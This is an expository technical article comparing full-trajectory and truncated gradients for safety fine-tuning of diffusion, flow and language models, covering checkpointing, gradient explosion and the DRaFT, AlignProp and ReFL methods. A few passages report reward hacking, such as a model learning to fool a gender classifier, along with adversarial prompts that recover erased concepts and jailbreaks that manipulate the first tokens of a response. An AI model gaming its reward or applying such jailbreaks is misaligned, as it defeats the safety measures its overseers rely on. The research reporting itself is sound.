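# Full-trajectory and truncated gradients in safety training of diffusion, flow and language models

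## Sampling chains, safety objectives and ways to get a gradient

Diffusion models, flow models and autoregressive language models generate an output in many steps. A diffusion or flow model starts from random noise and gradually turns it into an image or video. A language model starts from a prompt and adds one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The sequence of steps from noise or prompt to finished output is called the sampling chain.

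Safety training is further training that makes such a model less likely to produce unwanted output. The training objective usually evaluates the finished image or text, but the parameters being trained act at every sampling step, so training needs a way to carry that evaluation back along the chain. The most direct way is to differentiate the objective through every step, which gives the full-trajectory gradient. Leaving out the contribution of some steps, usually the early ones, gives a truncated gradient, which takes less computation but is no longer exact. Other methods never differentiate one step through another.

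### Three sampling chains

To train a diffusion model, one adds Gaussian noise to real images over $T$ small steps, typically 1,000, until almost nothing of the image remains. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ learns to predict the noise. Sampling runs the other way. It begins with pure noise $x_T$ and repeats one update. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, write it out in full, and in condensed form it is

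$$x_{t-1}=a_t\,x_t-b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+\sigma_t w_t .$$

Each step rescales the current state, subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise and adds $w_t$, a fresh draw of noise with scale $\sigma_t$. The noise schedule fixes the coefficients $a_t$ and $b_t$ in advance. If $\beta_t$ is the amount of noise for step $t$, $\alpha_t=1-\beta_t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of the $\alpha$ values up to $t$, then $a_t=1/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ and $b_t=\beta_t/\sqrt{\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)}$. In a text-to-image model, the network also takes the prompt as input. Faster samplers need only around 20 steps.

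Flow matching replaces the noise prediction with a velocity. The training path is a straight line from a clean sample to noise, and the network $v_\theta$ learns the direction of that line. Sampling follows the learned velocity back from noise in finite steps, known as Euler steps. In the notation of Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, lightly adapted, each step is

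$$x_{t-1}=x_t-h_t\,v_\theta(x_t,t),$$

where $h_t$ is the step size. Nothing random happens after the first draw of noise.

An autoregressive language model gives the probability of a response $y$ as a product, $p_\theta(y)=\prod_k p_\theta(y_k\mid y_1,\dots,y_{k-1})$, where the context also includes the prompt. Each step picks one token from a fixed vocabulary. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) puts all three generators into one framework, in which each reverses a process that gradually destroys information. The process adds noise to images, whereas it removes tokens from text one at a time from the end, so reversing it for text is next-token prediction.

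All three chains have the form $x_{t-1}=f_\theta(x_t,t,w_t)$, with $t$ counting down to 1 and the same $\theta$ at every step. Because the steps share $\theta$, an update computed from one step also changes the model's behaviour at all the others.

### Three safety objectives

A common objective is a classifier score for unsafe content. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines two existing safety checkers into a single score for how unsafe an image is. Evaluations often use a count instead. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) reports the number of nude body parts that the detector NudeNet finds, at a threshold of 0.6, in images generated from the 4,703 prompts of the I2P benchmark, which are designed to elicit inappropriate pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 646 detections before training and 15 after. A score can vary smoothly with the image and so have a useful derivative,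 but a count over a threshold does not, because it stays constant and then jumps.

Another objective is a target distribution over attributes such as gender or age. No single image can satisfy or violate it, so the loss must be computed over a batch. Shen and colleagues run a classifier on every image in the batch, then find the reassignment of images to classes that produces the target mix with the least total change. The loss pushes each image towards its assigned class, skipping images whose assignment is too uncertain. One of their targets is an uneven mix of 75% young and 25% old.

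Concept erasure aims to stop a model from generating a named concept. *EraseFlow* (Kusumba, Patel and colleagues, 2025), which needs no classifier, defines this goal with two prompts, a target such as "nudity" and a safe anchor such as "fully-dressed person". After training, the target prompt should produce the same distribution of images that the original model produced for the anchor.

A model that produced nothing but grey squares would pass a nudity classifier and contain no trace of an erased concept. Trainers therefore often add a reference penalty, a cost for moving away from the original model. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, use the objective

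$$\mathbb{E}\,r(x_0)-\alpha\sum_t \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_t)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{pre}}(\cdot\mid x_t)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward on the finished sample, $p_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is the original model, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far two distributions differ, and $\alpha$ (unrelated to $\alpha_t$) sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty does not guarantee that a better score means better behaviour. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the U-Net, the network that does the denoising, the model became better at misleading the gender classifier, which assigned one gender to faces that looked to people like the other. This is reward hacking, a rise in the measured reward without the improvement it was meant to measure. Erasure can also fail, and Kusumba and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial prompts, wordings or inputs chosen to get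 around the training, recovered concepts that the model had supposedly lost.

Both are cases of superficial change, which satisfies the training measure but fails further tests. A robust change survives new prompts, adversarial prompts, other samplers and further fine-tuning. The usual measure for adversarial prompts is the attack success rate, which is the share of them that still produce the unwanted content. The fall from 646 detections to 15 comes from one benchmark and one detector, so it isn't enough alone to establish whether the change is superficial or robust.

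### Carrying a final loss back to the steps

Let $L(x_0)$ be a differentiable loss on the finished sample, and hold the noise draws fixed. The parameters affect $x_0$ through every step, so the chain rule gives a sum with one term per step:

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta}=g\sum_{t=1}^{T}J_1J_2\cdots J_{t-1}\,D_t .$$

In this formula, $g=\partial L/\partial x_0$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the finished sample. $D_t=\partial f_\theta(x_t,t,w_t)/\partial\theta$ is the derivative of step $t$'s output with respect to the parameters, with the step's input held fixed. The step Jacobian $J_s=\partial f_\theta(x_s,s,w_s)/\partial x_s$ is the matrix of derivatives of step $s$'s output with respect to its input. Because $t$ counts down during sampling, the factors $J_{t-1},\dots,J_1$ belong to the steps after step $t$. The product is empty for the last step ($t=1$) and has $T-1$ factors for the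 first ($t=T$).

The full-trajectory gradient is this whole sum. Computing it takes a lot of memory, and long products of Jacobians can explode, so people look for shortcuts.

A truncated gradient keeps the terms for the last $K$ steps and drops the rest. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), which trains video models this way, describes it as a biased estimator of the full-chain gradient. In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe truncation in terms of individual steps, with the last $K$ receiving guidance from the reward on the finished sample and the others receiving none.

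A detached gradient keeps a term for every selected step but removes the links between them. It applies a stop-gradient, which treats a value as a constant during differentiation, to the network's input, while the direct path from each state to the next stays differentiable. In a flow model the step Jacobian is $J_t=I-h_t\,\partial v_\theta/\partial x_t$. Holding the network's input constant removes the second term, so $J_t$ becomes the identity $I$ and the sum reduces to $g\sum_t D_t$. In a diffusion model a scalar factor $1/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ remains at each step. If the stop-gradient covered the entire state, no gradient would reach the steps before the last.

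A two-step chain with a single parameter shows that neither truncating nor detaching the gradient is safe in general. Take $g=1$, $D_1=1$, $D_2=-4$ and $J_1=0.9$. The full-trajectory gradient is $1+0.9\times(-4)=-2.6$. Truncation to the last step gives $+1$, which has the wrong sign, so a small training step based on it would raise the loss. The detached gradient is $1-4=-3$, which is close to the exact value. If $J_1=-0.1$ instead, the last step shrinks any earlier change to a tenth of its size and reverses its sign. The full-trajectory gradient becomes $1.4$. Truncation still gives $+1$, which is now a fair approximation, but the detached gradient is still $-3$ and now has the wrong sign. *Half-order Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model* (2025) warns that a truncated gradient may not be a descent direction in real diffusion models either.

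### Policy gradients

A policy gradient doesn't require a differentiable loss or differentiable steps, unlike the methods described so far. It treats each step as a random decision, scores the finished output, and raises the probability of the sampled steps in proportion to that score. Uehara and colleagues describe diffusion this way, with each denoising step as a decision and a reward only at the end. The reward can be a human verdict or a count of detections, whereas direct backpropagation would first need a differentiable substitute.

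Statisticians knew both ideas long before anyone applied them to image generators. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) calls differentiating through a sample the "pathwise derivative" and the approach behind policy gradients the "score function" estimator. The pathwise estimator is less general because it requires knowing how the sample was generated, but it tends to have lower variance, according to *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019). The score-function estimator works for both continuous and discrete variables, as *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) notes. This suits language models, because a tiny change in $\theta$ usually leaves the chosen token unchanged, so the token's probability has a useful derivative but the token itself does not.

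For image models, the probability of a finished image is hard to compute because many different chains could lead to it. Methods in this family use the probabilities of the individual steps instead, as *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) explains. In a stochastic diffusion sampler, each step is drawn from a simple Gaussian. A flow sampler is deterministic, so it has no such probabilities until randomness is added. *CAST* (Yu and Lu, 2026) describes the usual way to add it, which comes from a method called Flow-GRPO. This method rewrites the flow as a random process with the same distribution at every noise level, so that each step is also drawn from a Gaussian.

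### Whole-trajectory objectives

A whole-trajectory objective is a loss computed from all the steps of a sampled chain. Despite the similar name, it is independent of the full-trajectory gradient. Such a loss can be optimized without any step Jacobians, and a loss that depends only on the finished image can have a full-trajectory gradient.

Trajectory balance is the main example. It comes from generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to sample outputs with probability proportional to a reward. In the form that Kusumba and colleagues give for diffusion, the loss is $\delta^2$, with

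$$\delta=\log Z+\sum_t\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)-\log R(x_0)-\sum_t\log q(x_t\mid x_{t-1}).$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $R$ is the reward, $q$ is the fixed process that adds noise, and $Z$ is a learned constant. The states $x_T,\dots,x_0$ enter as recorded data, so the gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

$$2\delta\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c).$$

All steps share the factor $2\delta$, and no $J$ appears. This structure is much closer to a policy gradient than to backpropagation through the sampler.

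*Improved off-policy training of diffusion samplers* (2024) notes that the objective therefore needs no backpropagation through the simulation and can learn from chains from any source, including an older version of the model. *Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control* (2024) likewise contrasts such objectives with approaches that differentiate through sampling. Memory is still a problem, however, because the square ties all the steps together. *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets* (2024) points out that the usual computation must either store the whole sampling sequence or take extra time to recompute parts of it. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) applies trajectory balance to language models, with a response in place of the chain of images.

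### Early steps and late steps

How much a truncated gradient loses depends on what the missing steps do. In image models, early denoising steps mostly determine the layout and late ones the detail. Yu and Lu measured this on three current models by comparing the prompt with the endpoint estimate at every step. The endpoint estimate is a one-step guess at the finished sample, made from a partly denoised state. The match improved steeply until 11% of the way through denoising for SD3.5-Large, 14% for Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% for FLUX.2-dev, then levelled off. The main layout was already visible by that point.

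That shows when the layout becomes visible, but an intervention gives better evidence of when it is determined. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) worked with FLUX.1 schnell, which needs only four steps, and suppressed the internal features that carry the word "cat" from the prompt. Suppressing them in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the images, while suppressing them in the last two never removed it. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that interventions changed the composition early, the style in the middle, and only minor texture at the end.

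Work on detecting unsafe images suggests that unsafe content can be identified before sampling ends. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) observes that the early steps largely determine the image, even if the prompt changes later, so it looks for unsafe content in the network's activations during those steps. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* takes its unsafe-content signal from the endpoint estimate before the chain has finished.

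On a chain of 25 steps, a bend at 14% falls within the first four. A gradient through only the last four steps has no term for those early steps. The update still changes them, because all the steps share parameters, but the gradient doesn't measure whether the change helps. Some models trained this way will probably learn to retouch an unsafe picture late in the chain while still composing it early on, though how often this happens is an empirical question.

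Language models can also settle a feature of their output in a short stretch of generation. Li and colleagues call this stretch a "critical window", and their theory covers whether an answer is safe or unsafe. The test is to cut some tokens off the end of a response, have the model regenerate the ending, and see whether the feature returns. With jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, the window can be at the very start of the response. Li and colleagues cite work in which manipulating the first few generated tokens was enough to jailbreak Llama models.

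## Backpropagating through the whole sampling chain

To compute a full-trajectory gradient, the trainer treats the sampler as a single very deep network. For each update, the sampler starts from a prompt and random noise and runs to the end while the software records every operation. A reward model or classifier then scores the finished sample. The software differentiates that score back through the recorded operations to the first sampling step, and an optimizer changes the parameters. Researchers have long used the same method, called backpropagation through time, to train recurrent neural networks, which apply the same weights at every position of a sequence.

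Writing out the step Jacobians would be hopeless. Stable Diffusion's sampler works on a latent, a compressed image of 16,384 numbers, so each Jacobian would have about 270 million entries. The backward pass instead carries one vector $\lambda_t$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the state $x_t$. With $g$, $J_t$ and $D_t$ as in the previous section, it starts from $\lambda_0=g$ and a running total $G=0$, and repeats

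$$G\leftarrow G+\lambda_{t-1}D_t,\qquad \lambda_t=\lambda_{t-1}J_t$$

for $t=1,\dots,T$, moving from the finished sample back towards the noise. Automatic differentiation computes both products directly, and the final $G$ is the full-trajectory gradient.

Before reaching the sampler, the gradient has to pass through the reward model and, in a latent model, the decoder that turns the latent into pixels. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this takes a lot of extra memory, especially for video, where the reward model may have to score dozens of frames.

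*Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) describes the result as "the exact gradient of the unrolled sampler". The gradient is exact only for the sampler and number of steps used in training. A user who switches to another sampler runs a different chain, whose gradient was not computed during training.

### Fitting the chain into memory

Differentiating a network requires its activations, the intermediate values its layers compute in the forward pass, and every sampling step adds more of them. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) introduced AlignProp and estimated how much memory this would take for Stable Diffusion. Ordinary training with one image at a time took about 20 GB, so a chain of 50 steps would need about 1 TB. They reduced this with existing techniques, low-rank adapters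 and gradient checkpointing.

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes $h=Wx+BAx$. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and an inner dimension of 8, this reduces the number of trained parameters from a million to 16,000. The added product starts at zero, so training begins from the original model's behaviour. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 800,000 parameters instead of 800 million and reported that this cut memory use by about half. Training still needed about 500 GB because activations continued to accumulate along the sampling chain.

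Gradient checkpointing reduces the memory needed to store activations. During sampling, the software saves only the input to each step. During the backward pass, it reruns each step from its saved input to recompute the activations, differentiates the step, and then discards the activations. The gradient stays the same as long as the rerun uses the same random draws. In AlignProp, this cut memory use from 512 GB to 15 GB, which fits on a single GPU. *DIA* (2025) uses a similar step-by-step decomposition, taken from the earlier method FlowGrad, to avoid storing the activations of the whole trajectory.

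Checkpointing saves memory but requires extra computation. Suppose a model takes 25 sampling steps, each step produces 10 GB of activations, a forward pass through the network takes 1 unit of computation and a backward pass takes 2. Without checkpointing, each update needs $25\times10=250$ GB and $25+50=75$ units. With checkpointing, only one step's activations are in memory at a time, so the update needs about 10 GB plus 25 saved inputs, which are tiny by comparison. The computation rises to $25+25+50=100$ units because every step runs forward twice. Checkpointing therefore cuts memory by a factor of about 25 and increases computation by a third. These figures leave out the weights, the decoder and the reward model. Generating the sample alone takes 25 units, so the backward phase, including the repeated forward passes, accounts for three quarters of the computation in a checkpointed update.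 Truncation can reduce this part.

Other methods reconstruct earlier states instead of saving them. DOODL uses reversible layers, and AdjointDPM solves a second differential equation backwards. Both are slow. *You Only Look One Step* (Dou, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that computing one gradient with respect to a latent model's starting noise took 17 seconds with AdjointDPM and 27 with DOODL, compared with about 2 seconds for a shortcut that differentiates a single step. Prabhudesai and colleagues also tried reversible layers and found them twice as slow as checkpointing, with a lower final reward.

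### How the gradient explodes or vanishes

Checkpointing makes the calculation possible on ordinary hardware, but the resulting gradients can still be useless for training. Each backward step multiplies the vector $\lambda$ by another Jacobian, so over many steps $\lambda$ can become enormous or negligible.

Suppose a flow model's state is a single number and sampling takes 25 Euler steps of size 0.04. Let $s$ be the rate at which the update direction $-v_\theta$ changes with the state. Each step then has $J=1+0.04s$. If $s=10$ at every step, $J=1.4$, and each step moves two nearby states 40% further apart. The first sampling step has 24 steps after it, so the gradient that reaches it has grown by a factor of $1.4^{24}$, about 3,200. If $s=-10$ at every step, $J=0.6$ and the factor is $0.6^{24}$, about 0.000005.

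This changes which steps contribute most to the update. If $D_t$ is the same at every step, the first five of the 25 steps supply 81% of the total gradient when $J=1.4$. When $J=0.6$, the last five supply 92%, so backpropagating through the whole chain uses more compute to get something very close to a truncated gradient. Smaller steps don't prevent the growth. With $N$ steps of size $1/N$ and a slope of 10, the factor is $(1+10/N)^{N-1}$, which rises towards $e^{10}$, about 22,000, as $N$ increases.

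The factor of 3,200 correctly describes how a change to the first step affects the finished sample, but only while the change is very small. On this estimate, shifting the first step's output by 0.001 should move the final value by 3.2, when image values typically run from −1 to 1. Any update of a practical size is too large for the gradient to be a good guide. *ReDiF* (2025) makes a related objection, that direct backpropagation evaluates early steps by "the local derivative of a single deterministic trajectory".

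A real state has thousands of dimensions, and a step can stretch some directions while it shrinks others. *Efficient Sparse Selective-Update RNNs for Long-Range Sequence Modeling* (2026) gives the general bound for recurrent networks: if no step stretches any direction by more than a factor $\rho$, then $n$ steps stretch it by at most $\rho^n$. The gradient must therefore vanish over a long chain if $\rho$ is below 1, but it may or may not explode if $\rho$ is above 1, so its growth has to be measured for each model. Dou and colleagues found that the gradient norm in Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose sharply with the number of steps they differentiated through.

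### What two experiments found in 2023

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the DRaFT method, provides the fullest test of the complete chain. The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with LoRA and checkpointing, using a deterministic 50-step sampler. The reward was Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), a model that predicts which images people prefer. After 10,000 updates, the full-trajectory gradient raised the average score from 0.2695 to 0.3033. A gradient through the last step alone reached 0.3467, more than twice the gain, with far less computation per update.

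Backpropagating through the full chain can train a model, but it worked poorly here. Clark and colleagues attribute this to exploding gradients, whose norm they saw grow with the length of the backward pass. However, they used the same hyperparameters for every variant, and a learning rate chosen for the full chain might have narrowed the gap.

Full backpropagation failed more severely for Prabhudesai and colleagues, whose model collapsed within two epochs and produced the same image whatever the prompt. Their method, AlignProp, avoids this by randomising how many steps the gradient passes through, so its published scores are not results for the full-trajectory gradient, even though the paper describes the method as end-to-end.

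They attributed the collapse to over-optimisation of the reward, but an oversized update could produce the same symptom. In *Simple Flow Gradient*, Tang, He and colleagues (2026) studied this in a robot-control model that generates each action in one step, with no sampling chain. They computed a single reward gradient and moved the model along it by various distances. A move of 0.01% of the parameter norm halved the robot's success rate, although a successful training run ended hundreds of times further from the starting point. A long chain that multiplies gradients by thousands would make oversized updates more likely.

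The reward at the moment of collapse should be high if the model has over-optimised and is probably low if an update has broken it. This test doesn't work with a safety classifier, because a model that produces the same harmless picture for every prompt gets a perfect score in both cases. The trainer also has to check whether harmless prompts still produce the images they describe.

Neither the collapse nor the underperformance in these experiments involved a safety objective. The closest either paper comes to one is removing objects from images. Clark and colleagues penalised an object detector's scores for people on the prompt "a farmer market", and after training the images showed only vegetables. Prabhudesai and colleagues used their randomised method to train a model to leave out books that the prompt had explicitly requested, and presented this as a simplified version of curbing harmful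 content. Both show that a detector's gradient can be used to remove objects from an image, but neither demonstration includes adversarial prompts. Shen and colleagues tried the exact gradient on a fairness objective, and it failed to train the model.

### Signs of failure

The most direct warning is the gradient norm at each step, the size of $\lambda_{t-1}D_t$, which the backward pass provides with almost no extra computation. The total norm isn't enough, because in the shrinking example above it would look normal even though the early steps contribute almost nothing. In image models these steps determine the layout, so a safety gradient that vanishes before reaching them loses their contribution, as a truncated gradient does.

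Another warning sign is a loss that does not fall. The loss varies with the prompts and noise, so it is better to track it on a fixed set of both. If it stalls, the trainer can try smaller and smaller steps down the same gradient on the same batch. If the gradient is exact and non-zero, a small enough step must lower the loss. If a smaller step works, the original update was too large. If no step size works, the likely cause is a programming error or rounding.

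The loss can also fall without the intended change to the images. Clark and colleagues trained a model so that an image classifier would label its pictures of mice, dogs and bears as cats. The animals kept their shapes but acquired cat-like textures. Training against a nudity classifier could fail in a similar way, changing the texture but leaving the nudity in place. *ReDiF* explains that backpropagation follows the scoring network's input gradient exactly, even where that gradient leads to reward hacking.

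Vanishing variety needs a measurement of its own. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, use DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of visual similarity. If $z(x)$ is its normalised feature vector for an image $x$, then

$$\mathrm{Div}=\mathbb{E}\big[1-z(x)^\top z(x')\big]$$

is the average distance between pairs of independent samples, and it falls to zero when they all look the same to the network. They compute it among images for one prompt. AlignProp's collapse ran across prompts as well, so comparing images from different prompts is also worthwhile. In safety training both checks belong on harmless prompts, because on unsafe ones some loss of variety may be intended.

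Generated images can lose variety even when gradients don't explode. Clark and colleagues tested several methods on an aesthetic reward with 45 animal prompts. The methods they compared, including those with truncated gradients, first improved the images but eventually produced near-copies of one high-scoring picture. Randomly switching off up to 95% of the reward network's units did not prevent this. Passaro and colleagues argue that a reference penalty protects variety only indirectly, because in practice it limits changes to the sampling dynamics and not to the distribution of finished images. They added a term for the distribution itself and got up to 29% more diversity than penalised baselines at the same reward. They used image-composition and text-rendering rewards and a training method that does not backpropagate through the sampling chain.

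### What clipping repairs

The standard response to exploding gradients is clipping. As the textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains, it rescales the gradient whenever its norm exceeds a threshold $c$:

$$G\leftarrow G\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{c}{\|G\|}\right).$$

Clipping gradients at a threshold $c$ prevents one huge gradient from damaging the model. Clark and colleagues varied $c$ from 0.001 to 1,000 using PickScore, a human-preference reward. Full-chain training improved substantially at the smallest threshold and struggled at the largest, while training through the last step alone was almost unaffected. Clipping probably helps partly because the optimizer keeps running averages of past gradients, so a single spike would otherwise distort many later updates.

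Even with clipping, the full gradient still performed worse than the shorter one. Clipping shortens the vector without changing its direction, so in the scalar example with $J=1.4$, the first five steps still supply 81% of the gradient. Clark and colleagues found that gradients through more than 30 steps were nearly perpendicular to the gradient through the last step. The long gradient might contain information about early steps that the short one lacks, or a few exploded terms might dominate it. The full chain's poor reward makes the second explanation more likely but doesn't prove it.

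Clipping cannot restore a vanished gradient because it only scales gradients down. It also doesn't correct a flawed reward, since the model still approaches the same bad optimum, only in smaller updates. Clipping $\lambda$ at every step of the backward pass instead would stop the growth as it occurs, but the result would no longer be the full-trajectory gradient.

A small gradient can still cause a large change in behaviour, so Tang and colleagues limit how much the model's outputs change. They measure how far an update moves the generated actions on a fixed set of situations and noise draws, and scale the update back if that change exceeds a bound. The same could be done for images with fixed prompts and noise. This guards against a single destructive update but, like ordinary gradient clipping, does not improve the update's direction.

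### Where the full chain is still in use

Few researchers use full backpropagation to train large image models. Lee and colleagues say it requires a prohibitive amount of memory at scale, and checkpointing only partly solves this problem. Full backpropagation is used mainly in robot control, where the sampling chains are short. Tang and colleagues fine-tune ten-step flow models with their bounded update and report improvement with either full or truncated backpropagation, so their results do not show that backpropagating through the full chain was necessary.

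*SAC Flow* (2025) addresses the instability by changing the velocity model's architecture. It treats the flow sampler as a recurrent network and uses gates or a transformer design to keep gradients stable through all the steps. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such remedies preserve the full multi-step model but add training overhead. They would also be awkward to use in safety training, which usually starts from a trained model with a fixed architecture. All this robotics work optimizes for task success, not safety.

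Backpropagation through the whole chain ought to be most likely to return in few-step image generators, which developers train to do in about four steps what used to take dozens. With the figures used above, a four-step chain needs 40 GB and 12 units of computation without checkpointing, or 10 GB and 16 units with it. The gradient also has fewer steps over which to grow. At a slope of 10, four steps of size 0.25 give $J=3.5$ and a factor of $3.5^3$, about 43, instead of 3,200. A real few-step model will have different slopes, so this only illustrates the effect of a shorter product.

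Recent methods for few-step generators mostly don't backpropagate through the whole sampling chain. In *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train four-step generators on preference and aesthetic rewards. They backpropagate the reward through only the last step and use a policy gradient for the first three, because those steps add fresh noise. They could also have differentiated through those steps by holding the noise fixed. In *FewStepRL*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on image and video generators and found reward gradients the most effective wherever the reward was differentiable and its gradient practical to compute. But each update differentiated through only one network evaluation, so the result is evidence for using the reward's gradient, not for sending it through the whole chain. Again,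 the rewards were for quality and prompt-following rather than safety.

Full-trajectory and truncated gradients are the same for a one-step generator, because there is only one step to backpropagate through. *Coupling Models for One-Step Discrete Generation* (2026) fine-tunes such a model by passing the reward gradient through the entire generator, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. This avoids the product of step Jacobians that can explode in a longer chain. However, the output is discrete, so training needs a smooth approximation of it. One approximation gives low-variance gradients but does not quite match how the model samples in use, and another matches more closely but gives noisier gradients.

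## Backpropagating through only the last few steps

The longest products of Jacobians belong to the early sampling steps, because every later step adds a factor. Truncation removes these products by differentiating only the end of the chain. The sampler still runs every step, but the software records only the last $K$. From the chain-rule sum, that leaves

$$G_K=g\sum_{t=1}^{K}J_1\cdots J_{t-1}\,D_t$$

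and drops the terms for steps $K+1$ to $T$.

### Four ways to cut the chain

DRaFT-K, from Clark and colleagues, computes this gradient. The sampler runs from noise to $x_K$, where a stop-gradient makes the state a constant. The last $K$ steps then run as usual, the reward model scores the finished image, and the software differentiates the score back to $x_K$. Setting $K=T$ gives the full-trajectory gradient. When $K=1$, the gradient reduces to $gD_1$, which contains no step Jacobian.

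DRaFT-LV (for "low variance") also trains only on the last step, but it computes several gradients from each finished image. After computing the DRaFT-1 gradient, it holds the image constant, adds fresh noise at the level of the last step, removes that noise with the network, and differentiates the reward of the result. It does this $n$ times and adds up the gradients. Each repeat is another sample of the last-step term, which reduces the variance of the estimate but adds no information about earlier steps. Clark and colleagues found that $n=2$ made training about twice as efficient as DRaFT-1, with about 10% more computation.

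ReFL, an earlier method, picks one late step at random. In the version that Clark and colleagues tested, it was one of the last 20 steps out of 50. The sampler runs to $x_t$ without recording anything, then jumps straight to the endpoint estimate

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},$$

and the reward model scores $\hat x_0$. If $\hat g$ is the gradient of the loss at $\hat x_0$, the training gradient is

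$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}\;\hat g\,\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\partial\theta}.$$

ReFL therefore keeps only one term of the sum and changes it. It replaces the product $J_1\cdots J_{t-1}$ with a single number and computes the reward gradient on a predicted image. The result matches a term of the original sum only at $t=1$, where ReFL and DRaFT-1 are the same method.

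AlignProp works like DRaFT-K but samples a new $K$ for each update. Prabhudesai and colleagues sampled $K$ uniformly between 0 and 50 on a 50-step chain, so an update may backpropagate through almost the whole chain or almost none of it.

The table compares memory and computation for the 25-step model used earlier, with 10 GB of activations per step, 1 unit of computation for a forward pass and 2 for a backward pass. ReFL's range is scaled to the last 10 steps, and the figures for the two methods with a random cut are averages.

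| Method | Terms kept | Computation | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-1 | $t=1$ | 27 units | 10 GB |
| DRaFT-LV, $n=2$ | $t=1$, sampled three times | 33 units | 10 GB |
| DRaFT-4 | $t=1$ to $4$ | 33 units | 40 GB |
| DRaFT-4 with checkpointing | $t=1$ to $4$ | 37 units | 10 GB |
| ReFL | one late step, altered | 22.5 units | 10 GB |
| AlignProp with checkpointing | $t=1$ to a random $K$ | 64 units | 10 GB |
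| Full chain with checkpointing | all 25 | 100 units | 10 GB |

Generating the image takes 25 units for every method except ReFL, which stops early, and this limits how much computation truncation can save. Recording four steps instead of one raises computation by only 22%, so memory is the stronger reason to keep $K$ at 1, though checkpointing mostly removes that reason.

### Why the shortened gradient is biased

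Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-order Informed Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model*, state the error as a proposition. They assume that the reward $R$ and the sampling steps are differentiable almost everywhere, with bounded gradients. The full-trajectory gradient, averaged over the noise draws, then equals the true gradient of the expected reward. The truncated gradient misses it by

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]-\mathbb{E}[G_K]=\mathbb{E}\Big[g\sum_{t=K+1}^{T}J_1\cdots J_{t-1}\,D_t\Big],$$

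where $g$ is now the gradient of the reward. The right-hand side is the average of the missing terms. Ren and colleagues call this structural bias. It comes from the position of the cut, so a larger batch or more noise draws will not reduce it.

The proposition doesn't give the size of the missing part, which depends on $J$. In the one-dimensional chain from the previous section, with $D_t$ equal at every step, the last four of 25 steps supply 87% of the gradient when $J=0.6$ and less than 0.1% when $J=1.4$. But in that second case, the exact gradient is also reliable only for tiny updates. The bias is therefore largest where the missing terms are least usable, which is how a biased gradient can train a model better than an exact one.

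### When a random cut removes the bias

Prabhudesai and colleagues justify their random $K$ by citing earlier work on recurrent networks, in which varying the truncation length reduced the bias. Whether varying the length removes the bias entirely depends on the weights given to the terms.

Suppose $K$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 50. The term for step $t$ enters an update only when $K\ge t$, which has probability $p_t=(51-t)/50$. The last step always counts, step 25 counts in 52% of updates, and the first sampling step counts in 2%. The average update is therefore

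$$\mathbb{E}_K[G_K]=g\sum_{t=1}^{50}p_t\,J_1\cdots J_{t-1}\,D_t .$$

Every step now has some influence, but the early ones have far too little. Dividing each term by $p_t$ whenever it appears would correct its average weight and make the estimate unbiased. AlignProp's published formula omits this division, so its random cut spreads the bias over the chain instead of removing it.

Suppose the last step of a two-step chain contributes $+1$ to the gradient and the earlier step contributes $-1.5$, so the exact gradient is $-0.5$. If $K$ is 1 or 2 with equal probability, the unweighted updates are $+1$ and $-0.5$. Their average is $+0.25$, which has the wrong sign. Weighting doubles the earlier step's contribution when it is included, so the updates become $+1$ and $-2$, which average to the exact gradient of $-0.5$.

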